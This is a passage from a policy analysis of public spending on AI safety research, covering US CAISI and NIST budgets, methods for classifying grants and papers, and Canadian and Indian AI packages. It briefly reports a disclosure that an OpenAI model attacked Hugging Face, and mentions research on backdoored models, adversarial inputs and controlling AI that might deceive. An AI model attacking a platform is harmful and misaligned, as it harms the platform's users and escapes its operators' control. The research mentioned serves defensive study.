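CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement that accompanied the spending bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less without going against the statement.

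For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $27 million, an increase of $16 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing. The $27 million is part of a $73 million request for AI at NIST, which would also pay for 34 new posts. AI was a rare exception in a request that would cut NIST's overall budget by 54 percent, although two thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress added for 2026.

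Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the committee had unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorize, but not provide, $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the president had already requested for 2027. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. The $20 million seems to be a placeholder, since the House Science Committee's (2026) text of the bill also provides for a possible study to recommend an amount.

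The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own spending bill for science agencies later, on 12 November 2026. The summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, more than the president requested, but no separate figure for CAISI. Congress put CAISI's 2026 amount in the accompanying statement rather than the bill, so any 2027 amount may be in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A figure there would only be a proposal. The bill itself, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), carries a notice that it is a draft for the committee's use.

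By mid-November the committee's chair hadn't said whether or when it would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Until Congress passes a full-year law, agencies depend on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that the stopgap keeps military construction largely at 2026 levels. If it funds NIST on the same terms, CAISI has about $2 million for the first ten weeks of the fiscal year.

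A journalist could therefore write any of these headlines about the same centre in the same year.

| Amount | What it is | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Maximum set for 2026 | AI testing centre's budget flat for third year |
| $16 million | Increase requested for 2027 | White House seeks $16 million more for AI testing |
| $27 million | Total requested for 2027 | White House wants to more than double AI centre's budget |
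| $73 million | Request for all of NIST's AI work | Standards agency seeks $73 million for AI |
| $120 million | Six years of authorizations in H.R. 9363 | House panel backs $120 million for AI centre |
| $100 million a year | Withdrawn amendment | AI centre needs $100 million a year, says congressman |

Every headline is accurate, but only the first is about money that CAISI has received, and even that isn't a record of spending. After the president signs an appropriation, NIST drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the funds arrive (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*). CAISI then has to hire people and sign contracts. At the July hearing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said hiring was difficult because people who can test advanced models earn far more in industry.

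### Safety work described as dominance

According to the House Science Committee's briefing paper, NIST's case to Congress for CAISI's increase was that the money would speed up innovation, spread American AI around the world and secure "technological and marketplace dominance" over other countries' companies. Because NIST didn't present the increase as safety spending, a strict reader of stated purposes would classify all $16 million as capabilities or deployment.

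The tasks differ from the slogan. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems to identify their "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats". The other $5 million would pay for studying the most advanced models and publishing evaluations of them, and is also meant to promote AI that protects free speech and American values. Finding vulnerabilities and threats is the kind of work AISI does in Britain.

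The stated purpose is worth taking seriously because a centre that must justify its budget by American market share may prefer tests that make Chinese models look bad, and may hesitate to publish a serious flaw in an American one. The instructions from Congress are also partly consistent with that purpose. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that Congress told NIST in the 2026 deal to evaluate both American and Chinese AI capabilities. Comparing the two countries' models could help officials prepare for dangerous systems, but it could also serve as market research.

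But agencies write budget justifications to persuade, and under this administration they have to promise that almost every AI programme will contribute to American dominance. People seeking money for safety have adapted their language accordingly. House members, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), used a single phrase to ask appropriators to fund NIST's work on AI innovation, interpretability and testing. When supporters of safety research and supporters of faster innovation describe their aims in the same words, those words are poor evidence of what the money will fund.

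The centre's name is no better a guide. H.R. 9363 would change it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An analyst who classified the centre by name, without examining its tests, would have counted it as safety in 2024, dropped it when "standards" replaced "safety", and might restore it if "security" replaced "standards".

CAISI's tasks should therefore decide its classification, with the use of its results as a check. Obernolte gave one indication of how lawmakers expect to use those results when he told the hearing that CAISI's work was urgent, citing as proof OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On this evidence, CAISI's existing $10 million belongs in the strict count, though with less confidence than AISI's budget. The same applies to the $11 million for evaluations if Congress provides it. The $5 million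 belongs only in the broad count, because checking models for American values isn't safety research and the request doesn't separate the two.

### Science and defence

Much larger sums go to using AI. The best-known science programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for research with AI. Using the platform to search for better battery materials is deployment, and training a new scientific model on it is capabilities research. Neither counts as safety, but a study of whether these models could help someone design a weapon would.

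Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported in July that the $5 billion would come as overall federal research funding was about to decline. The pledge is nearly twice the whole AI research request for 2026. Before comparing the two, an analyst would need to know how many years the pledge covers and how much of it is new. The analyst also shouldn't add the pledge to a separate figure for the Genesis Mission unless a document shows that the two don't overlap.

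The cross-cut covers only research and development, so it omits the largest defence items, which are purchases. The Pentagon and its agency for high-risk research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), account for $636 million of the cross-cut's AI request for 2026, or 23 percent. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration's 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for producing more drones. The infrastructure alone would cost 16 times as much as all the research in the 2026 cross-cut, and about 1,700 times as much as CAISI's request.

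This money is far from certain. The administration asked for it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. House appropriators called that strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion reconciliation request into its ordinary defence bill. MeriTalk reports that the priorities this would fund include missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions. Anyone citing the $46 billion for AI infrastructure would need to check whether it is in the ordinary bill, the reconciliation request, or neither.

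As with Britain's drones, only part of the drone money could count as AI spending. The AI infrastructure is clearly AI spending, but its purpose is unclear. Military researchers could use the computers to test whether a targeting system fails in fog, to train a more capable one, or to run existing software. If the usual default for computers whose operators name no projects were applied, the whole $46 billion would go into the broad count and dwarf every other item. It is better to report such a sum separately as uncategorized until the Pentagon describes the users.

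### Safety programmes inside the research agencies

NSF and DARPA both fund research that would qualify as safety, but the NITRD cross-cut has no lines for individual programmes. For example, the $10.9 million of announced awards from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme would be included in NSF's core AI figure, which was $549 million in 2025. Finding similar programmes means reading NSF's grants or classifying a sample of them.

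DARPA's programmes are harder to classify because military reliability and safety overlap. One of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, developed defences against inputs designed to fool models. An opponent might put a pattern on a tank that causes an image classifier to classify the tank as a bus. This is security of AI, and the research could protect a hospital or a self-driving car. It also makes a weapon more effective, so it needs both labels unless the project descriptions show that preventing serious harm was the main aim.

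The cross-cut shows a $242 million request for DARPA's core AI research in 2026, down from an estimated $324 million in 2025. It lists no other AI spending by DARPA, even though the agency requested $1 billion for electronics research and $196 million for cyber security. It seems more likely that DARPA doesn't report the AI-related part of these programmes than that none of the money supports AI. If so, the cross-cut understates both the AI total and any safety research in those programmes.

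The National Security Agency and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the spy agencies, take part in NITRD but have no rows in its budget tables. IARPA's TrojAI programme was publicly funded safety research on how to detect hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model, but no breakdown of the $2.8 billion would show it.

### A floor without a ceiling

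For fiscal 2026, the published accounts support a strict count of $10 million, the money for CAISI. This is about 0.35 percent of the $2.8 billion request, though the percentage is only approximate because it compares an appropriation with a request. If Congress provided about $3.2 billion for AI research, the share would be 0.31 percent. An analyst who believes that CAISI mainly serves American competitiveness would move the $10 million to the broad count, leaving the strict count at zero.

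The real amount is almost certainly higher than the $10 million that the accounts document. NSF's safety awards show that agencies also fund safety research outside CAISI, but the awards came from earlier budgets and pay researchers over several years, so they can't simply be added to the 2026 figure. If safety's share of federal AI research were 2.8 percent, as it was in the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller searched, federal safety research would come to about $79 million, eight times the documented amount. That is a guess, because the safety share of government grants may be higher or lower than that of conference papers.

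Adding the rest of NIST's AI money brings the broad count to $55 million, or about 2 percent of the request. Including it is defensible because measurement and standards work can help prevent serious harm. The full broad count could be higher, because $55 million covers only the parts with a published amount.

These figures don't put a reliable ceiling on safety spending. Dividing core AI equally among its six areas of focus would give "Security and resilience" $306 million, or 11 percent of the AI total, but nothing suggests that the areas are of equal size, and safety research may come under several of them. Even the full $2.8 billion isn't a true ceiling, because it leaves out the intelligence agencies, whatever DARPA doesn't report, and anything Congress added to the request. Defence computing makes the problem worse, since a single unexplained purchase could be many times larger than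 the whole research budget.

NITRD could narrow the range with little extra work. Agencies already estimate how much of their robotics or cyber security research supports AI, and they could estimate in the same way how much of their AI research is meant to prevent serious harm. The new estimates would be useful only if officials looked at individual projects. If each agency applied a fixed percentage every year, as NIH seems to do for AI, the cross-cut would include a safety figure that no one had checked against the grants.

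## Classifying research grants by hand and by machine

Official American and British accounts don't show how much of the money for AI research grants goes to safety. But the main research funders in both countries publish databases of the projects they support, so an outsider can estimate the share by reading what each grant is for. The work has six steps:

1. Collect all of a funder's grants for a fixed period and remove duplicates.
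2. Filter out the grants that aren't about AI.
3. Draw a random sample, unless a computer is going to classify every grant.
4. Label each grant, using a test for safety written down beforehand.
5. Add up the money behind each label, since a plain count treats a $100,000 award and a $10 million award alike.
6. Report how far the result could be wrong.

### A hand count of NSF grants

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, did this in *Trust Issues* for NSF's computer science directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, covering fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The researchers searched NSF's award database for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "RL" (for reinforcement learning). They chose broad terms to miss as little as possible, and got about 1,000 awards a year, many of which weren't about AI. They then drew 100 awards at random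 from each year and read the titles and abstracts.

They sorted the awards into six AI categories, plus "other" for awards that turned out not to be about AI.

| Category | What it covers | Share of AI money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Keeping models reliable in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, and finding out how they fail | About 6% |
| Interpretability | Explaining a model's decisions, such as why a program scores one CV above another | About 2% |
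| Fairness | Removing racial, gender or other biases from models | About 2% |
| Privacy | Training models without exposing personal data | Rose from under 1% to 5% or more |
| Capabilities | Making models better at a task; university computing clusters | 85–90%, together with applications |
| Applications | Using existing AI in another field, such as climate science | Included above |

FAS calls the first four subjects trustworthy AI. Projects mainly about one of them received 10 to 15 percent of the AI money each year, with no clear trend. The share over the five years rises to about 18 percent if projects with one of these subjects as a secondary aim are included. Only privacy clearly grew, from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent according to the study's summary, or from under 1 percent to over 6 percent according to its body.

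Reading the grants turned up far more than a search for programme names would have. NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI spent around $20 million a year, about 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million that went to AI research across the agency. The share that FAS found in the computer science directorate was at least four times as large.

The figures for trustworthy AI overstate safety research in the narrower sense. Excluding fairness and privacy leaves about 8 percent for robustness and interpretability, and some of that work has little to do with preventing serious harm. One of FAS's examples of robustness research is a project that stops a computer vision model from learning spurious patterns, whatever the model is used for.

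FAS put university computing clusters under capabilities because they are useful for AI research in general. That suits a strict count, but a broad count would treat part of their cost as safety spending. The study is also out of date, since its sample ends in September 2022, before NSF called for proposals under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

### What a sample of 100 can show

FAS asks readers to treat its estimates cautiously, and the small sample size is one reason to do so. If we assume that 60 of the 100 awards in one year's sample concern AI, and that seven of those are mainly about trustworthy AI, the share is 7/60, or 11.7 percent. A different random sample might have contained four such awards, or eleven.

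The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small counts, gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of AI awards, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval runs from about 6 to 22 percent. The value of n is 60 rather than 100 because the other 40 awards are not for AI and so don't show how AI money is divided.

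With a range this wide, year-to-year movements between 10 and 15 percent could easily be chance. The samples were also too small to reveal a modest change, so the lack of a trend doesn't show that NSF's priorities stayed the same. Pooling the years would narrow the range. If all five samples looked like this one, 35 of 300 AI awards would be about trustworthy AI, and the range would be 9 to 16 percent.

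Figures for single subjects are even less reliable. In a sample of 60 grants, a share of 2 percent is about one grant. The growth in privacy research might be an increase from one grant in 2018 to four in 2022. If privacy's true share had been the same in both years, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. FAS has somewhat better evidence than those two years alone, because the increase began around 2020 and lasted.

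An analyst would have to read about 430 of the 1,000 awards to estimate one year's share to within three percentage points. At three minutes each, that would take about 21 hours.

### Why weighting by money widens the range

The calculation above counts all grants equally, but measuring spending requires weighting them by their dollar value. Suppose that 59 of the 60 AI grants are worth $500,000 each and the last is a $10 million research centre. The centre accounts for a quarter of the money. If seven grants are about trustworthy AI, they receive 33 percent of the money if the centre is one of them and 9 percent if it isn't. The result also depends heavily on whether the random draw included the centre at all.

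A common rule of thumb for the loss of precision is

effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the award sizes divided by their average. If the two are equal, which is plausible for a funder that supports both individual researchers and large centres, 60 grants are only as informative as 30 grants of equal size. The range for the 11.7 percent share then widens from 6–22 percent to about 4–28 percent. The best remedy is to read every large award and sample only the small ones.

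Award size can also vary by subject, in which case counting grants misstates each subject's share of spending, no matter how many grants are counted. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, used a language model to classify all 58,746 projects that NIH funded in fiscal 2025. AI projects made up 15.9 percent of the projects but received 13.4 percent more money on average than the others, so their share of the money was about 17.7 percent.

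Their count also shows that the spending total depends heavily on whether it includes each project's whole cost. The 9,363 AI projects received an average of $675,129 each, or $6.3 billion altogether. That is more than the $4.2 billion in the official government-wide cross-cut for AI research, presumably because the cross-cut includes only part of the cost of many medical projects.

### Finding AI grants with key terms

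A computer can filter larger collections. The OECD tried this in its Fundstat project, which began with *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, a study of 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Union. The OECD counts a project as AI-related if its abstract contains one core term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones. "Neural network" is ambiguous because it can also refer to cells in a brain.

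The researchers built the list by combining two existing lists of AI terms and converting each term into a vector, a string of numbers that represents how people use it. They then searched AI journals for other words with similar vectors and removed those that were too ambiguous. Finally, they repeated the search in the funders' own databases, since grant applicants may use different words from journal authors. Funders with confidential records can run the OECD's code themselves and send back only the totals, which helps agencies that don't publish abstracts.

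By this method, AI funding grew seventeenfold from 2001 to 2019, starting at $207 million. Part of the increase came from databases that had no records for the early years. Among funders with consistent records, AI funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. A count of safety funding that added new funders over time would exaggerate growth in the same way.

For Fundstat, the OECD used topic modelling to see what kinds of AI research governments fund. This method groups projects by the words that tend to occur together in them. It found 21 topics under five themes: general techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and a mixed theme of training and social impact. Fundstat didn't measure safety, which isn't one of the themes, and a subject that makes up a few percent of projects could easily go unnoticed within larger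 topics.

The same rule would work badly for safety because safety terms are more ambiguous. It might count an abstract about the "robust control" of a jet engine as safety research. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2023 that the choice of method affects the findings even in searches for AI publications.

The OECD has since moved towards models that learn from examples. *Measuring governments’ R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) used automatic tools to find pandemic research and sort it by the World Health Organization's priorities. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on researchers' assessments of how their work related to the United Nations' development goals. The model can link one project to several goals.

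AI safety isn't one of those goals, but a funder could adapt the method. It could ask grant holders whether their work is meant to reduce serious harm from AI, and separately whether it is likely to make AI more capable. A model trained on the answers could give every grant the two labels needed for strict and broad counts. Researchers know their projects better than outside readers do, but they would have a reason to exaggerate if future funding depended on their answers. Asking after the award and keeping individual answers confidential would weaken that incentive.

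### Counts of safety papers

The most developed safety classifiers sort research papers rather than grants. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs one of the largest. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. The definition covers bias, explainability, alignment, monitoring and robustness, but excludes most privacy research, which FAS included, and the use of AI to detect cyber intrusions.

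*Documentation* describes how ETO built its classifier. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as about safety or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules, most based on keywords, phrases or dates. Together, the rules produced provisional labels for those articles and 15,000 others, and a statistical model learned from these labels.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, still around 2 percent because the rest of AI research was growing too. For 2019 to 2024, the latest data, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine,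 roughly a tenth of AI research, so safety's share for those years is a little under 3 percent.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a newer count, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A cheap language model screened every paper and kept the doubtful ones. A second model then read the remaining abstracts with more detailed instructions and dropped papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1 percent. Safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 6.4 percent in 2025, when safety overtook ethics.

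| Count | What it covers | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAS | Money for AI from NSF's computer science directorate | 2018–2022 | 10–15% trustworthy AI, including 6% robustness and safety |
| ETO | AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | About 2% safety |
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers at 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2.8% safety only |
| Silva | Papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% safety |

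The last two results mostly count different papers, so they confirm each other less than they appear to. Silva was able to match 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, and classified only 27 percent of them that way. Silva put another 31 percent in a separate category for reliability and explanation, 32 percent in general machine learning, and most of the rest in ethics. For ethics papers, the two studies agreed 81 percent of the time.

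The main reason is that Roytburg and Miller used an older, broader definition that includes making any model robust. Silva counted only work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The totals were close partly because Silva, despite using a narrower definition, counted many papers that the other study lacked. Roytburg and Miller's data, for instance, didn't include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences.

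If robustness and interpretability grants split the same way as Roytburg and Miller's papers, FAS's figure of 8 percent of NSF's AI money would fall to about 2 percent. This is only a rough guess, since grants from 2018 may differ from papers published in 2025.

Silva adopted the narrow definition to criticise it. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities, so a growing safety count is little evidence that research addresses racial harms. The count is also a poor measure of research on the catastrophes that people often cite as the reason to fund safety. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72 percent of the papers, while controlling AI systems that might misbehave, AI deception, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers. A funder with a respectable safety share could be spending almost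 nothing on these four subjects.

Papers are an imperfect substitute for grants. Companies write many of them, a paper has no dollar amount attached, and the grant that funded it may be several years old. Still, the fourfold rise between 2023 and 2025 suggests that a count of recent grants would differ from FAS's.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A classifier's raw count can be badly wrong even if it is right about most grants. Two error rates are needed to correct it. Sensitivity is the proportion of safety grants that the classifier recognises, and specificity is the proportion of other grants that it correctly leaves out. The corrected share is

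true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a classifier labels 10 percent of grants as safety, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 6.7 percent. In a set of 1,000 grants, about 67 are safety grants, and the classifier finds 53 of them. It also mislabels 5 percent of the other 933, or 47 grants, as safety. Nearly half of the 100 grants it labels as safety are therefore mistakes.

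Specificity matters most when safety grants are rare, because a small error rate then applies to a very large group of other grants. Setting the sensitivity in the example to 0.70 or 0.90 changes the corrected safety share only to 7.7 or 5.9 percent. But if the analyst estimated specificity by checking 200 non-safety grants and the classifier got ten wrong, the real error rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 percent, and the corrected share anywhere from 1.5 to 9 percent.

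The error rates must also come from the same kind of grants as the count. ETO reports that in a test, 73 percent of the articles its classifier labeled as safety were about safety, and that the classifier found 80 percent of the safety articles. These figures and ETO's other scores imply that it wrongly labeled about 13 percent of the test articles that were not about safety. If it made this error at the same rate across all AI research, it would label at least 13 percent of articles as safety, but it labels only 2 or 3 percent. Putting the test's error rates into the formula would therefore give a negative share.

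The likely explanation is that ETO's staff had deliberately gathered articles that might be about safety, to give the classifier examples to learn from. These articles are much harder to tell apart than a typical safety article and a typical article on speech recognition. The test scores are useful for comparing versions of the classifier, but correcting the total would require a random sample of AI articles.

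An analyst who has time to read a few hundred grants can get a better estimate by having the classifier sort the grants into two piles and checking both. In the example, reading all 100 grants labelled as safety would confirm 53. Reading a random 200 of the other 900 might turn up three that the classifier missed, which suggests about 13 or 14 in the whole pile. The total is again 6.7 percent, but the range is now about 6 to 9 percent, because only the number of missed grants is still uncertain. To estimate safety's share of the money, the analyst should also read every large award among the other 900, since one missed centre could be worth more than all the small grants combined.

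### When two readers disagree

All these corrections depend on a human reader knowing the right label. ETO had other researchers relabel 256 of its articles using the same written definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75 percent of the time. A classifier that disagrees with a single reader in a fifth of cases may be no less reliable than a second reader.

The percentage of agreement can mislead when most grants aren't about safety. Suppose two people each label ten grants out of 100 as safety, but only five of these are the same grants. They agree on those five and on 85 others, so their agreement is 90 percent. But two people who each picked ten grants at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

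kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa in this example is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When two readers agree on only half of each other's safety grants, kappa is a better measure of their agreement than the raw rate of 0.90.

Silva found a similar gap after running a second language model on part of the collection. The two models agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main aims, but their kappa was only 0.46. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here, and another measure that allows for this gave 0.79. Publishing the full table of which rater chose which label avoids the need to choose between the measures.

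One of Silva's authors read the papers on which the two models disagreed and judged the main model right in 29 of 34 cases about a paper's aims, but in only 12 of 30 about the first screening. In the other 18 screening cases, the main model had kept papers it should have dropped, as expected from a screen designed to keep doubtful cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the count.

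The strict and broad counts can account for disagreements between readers. The strict count includes only grants that both readers label as safety, while the broad count also includes grants that only one of them labels that way. In the example with 100 grants, the strict count is five and the broad count is 15. FAS also published its sampled grants with their labels, so that sceptics can relabel them.

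### How applicants' wording affects the count

Human readers and automated classifiers both rely on how applicants describe their work, so the measured share of safety research can change when applicants adjust their wording to suit funders, even if the research stays the same. FAS sorted grants by the aims stated in their titles and abstracts, and acknowledges that full applications may include other aims.

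A classifier that relies too much on literal wording can also miss relevant projects. Silva's classifier missed some abstracts about Black patients because the abstracts used phrases such as "dark-skinned patients". A safety classifier could likewise miss a project to prove that a program never exceeds its permissions if the abstract described the project only as mathematics.

Applicants now also write with the help of language models. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, compared recent NSF and NIH abstracts with those from 2021 and found that signs of such help rose sharply from 2023. Among projects by the same researcher, those written with more help tended to be closer to what the agency had funded the year before. NSF awards with high use ranked about five places lower than those with low use on a 100-point ranking of distinctiveness.

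When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite the abstracts from 2021, the abstracts remained about as distinctive as before, which suggests that the ideas are converging, not just the style. The study shows a correlation and didn't look at safety wording. Still, if an agency has just funded many trustworthy AI projects, new applications may start to resemble them, and an abstract won't show whether the research itself is similar. Analysts should therefore measure a classifier's error rates again on each year's grants.

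One of FAS's own recommendations would make later counts harder. FAS suggests that NSF could ask every AI applicant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and tell reviewers to favour projects that do. This might improve the research, but it would also put safety language into almost every application, and a classifier using those statements could label nearly the whole budget as safety.

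To test how much a count depends on wording, an analyst can take 100 grants labelled as safety, delete the sentences about motivation and expected benefits, and have someone else label what remains. If 30 grants lose the label, almost a third of the count came from how applicants described their aims, not from their research plans. For grants that are a few years old, the resulting papers are better evidence than the stated aims or the research plans.

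## What share goes to safety in different countries

Canada and India both publish AI spending packages with a separate line for safety. Canada's line is about 2 percent of the package, and India's is at most 0.2 percent. Britain's strict share is probably between 6 and 11 percent, while the documented American share is about 0.35 percent. The four figures can't be ranked against each other because the governments include different things in their totals.

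| Package | AI total | Safety item | Years | Strict share | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 | C$2,405 million | C$50 million for a safety institute | Five, from 2024-25 | 2.1% | Research council grants |
| Canada, 2026 | C$2,300–2,700 million | C$50 million more for the institute | Mostly five, from 2026 | 1.9–2.2% | Grant to LawZero, a safety non-profit; stake in the AI company Cohere |
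| India, 2024 | Rs 10,372 crore | Rs 20.46 crore for "Safe & Trusted AI" | Five, from 2024 | At most 0.2% | AI spending by other ministries and the states |

(C$ means Canadian dollars. A crore is ten million, so India's safety line is 204.6 million rupees.)

### Canada

In April 2024 Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a C$2.4 billion AI package. It included C$2 billion for computing power, C$200 million for start-ups and for adoption in industries such as farming, and C$100 million to help smaller firms build and use AI. The rest was C$50 million for retraining workers, C$5.1 million for an office to enforce a proposed AI law, and C$50 million for a new AI safety institute, which is the only item that belongs in the strict count.

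The periods match, so the share needs no correction for time. The institute's money covers five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*, and so does the computing money, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024*. That gives the institute about C$10 million a year. Its opening in November 2024 added nothing, since Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes it as part of the same C$2.4 billion. (The institute's initials are CAISI, like those of the American centre, so a search by abbreviation will mix the two.)

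The table gives only strict shares because a broad share would be of little use here. The announcement listed no projects that would use the computers, so the default rule for computing power would put the whole C$2 billion in the broad count and raise the share to 85 percent.

The November 2025 budget had a C$925.6 million plan for public AI infrastructure, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). Most of this was old money. The Dais' *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget*, by a Canadian policy institute, found that almost 90 percent of the budget's direct AI funding wasn't new, because it drew on computing money announced in 2024. Adding the 2025 plan to the 2024 package would probably count hundreds of millions of dollars twice. (The Dais gives the earlier sum as "$800 billion", which must be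 a slip for million.)

Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, launched a new strategy in June 2026. Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) says the government will expand the safety institute but gives no amount for it and no total for the strategy. Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives the institute another C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. The total is less certain. BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* puts it at C$2.3 billion, while the law firm Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) puts the initial investment at C$2.7 billion. Neither explains the difference, but the institute's share is similar under both, at 2.2 percent of the lower figure and 1.9 percent of the higher.

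The largest known budget lines are C$700 million for access to computing power, C$500 million for a fund that will invest in technology companies, and C$500 million for regional AI programmes. The government announced the regional money again in October 2026. BetaKit's *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up* shows that this announcement fulfilled the June promise, so the money counts only once towards the total.

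Some related items have no published amount. In its strategy, the government promises a certification programme for trustworthy AI products and more money for standards. It is also considering a Technology Stability Board to assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control, according to BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?*. The board's assessments could resemble AISI's research, but there is no budget to count because the government is still "exploring" the idea.

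A grant to LawZero, a Montréal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, could change Canada's share more than all of these. In September 2026 Canada promised it C$150 million and Germany promised it €100 million. LawZero (2026) gives the joint sum as up to C$300 million. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system meant to reason openly from evidence without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero expects it to provide guardrails for companies' models. Delaney and colleagues found that companies have published little on systems that are safe by design.

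LawZero is in the broad count only, because a project expected to make AI more capable is labelled as both safety and capabilities. LawZero describes its goal as "advanced, safe and capable AI" and expects its system to speed up scientific discovery, and Canada's AI minister presented the money as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity. There is also a case for including LawZero in the strict count, since its purpose is safety, its plans match that purpose, and a guardrail has to be capable enough to understand the model it guards. Including it would add C$150 million to both the safety spending and the C$2.7 billion total, raising Canada's strict share from 1.9 to 7 percent.

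### India

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question, breaks down the mission's budget as follows.

| Component | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, to develop Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
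| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The mission set aside five times as much for overheads as for safe and trusted AI. The 0.2 percent figure probably overstates safety spending on a strict count, because the ministry uses the wider official category. The ministry had selected eight projects by December 2024. Judging by their titles, four are about bias, fairness or privacy: reducing bias in datasets, reducing bias in health care, assessing the fairness of models, and training models without exposing private data.

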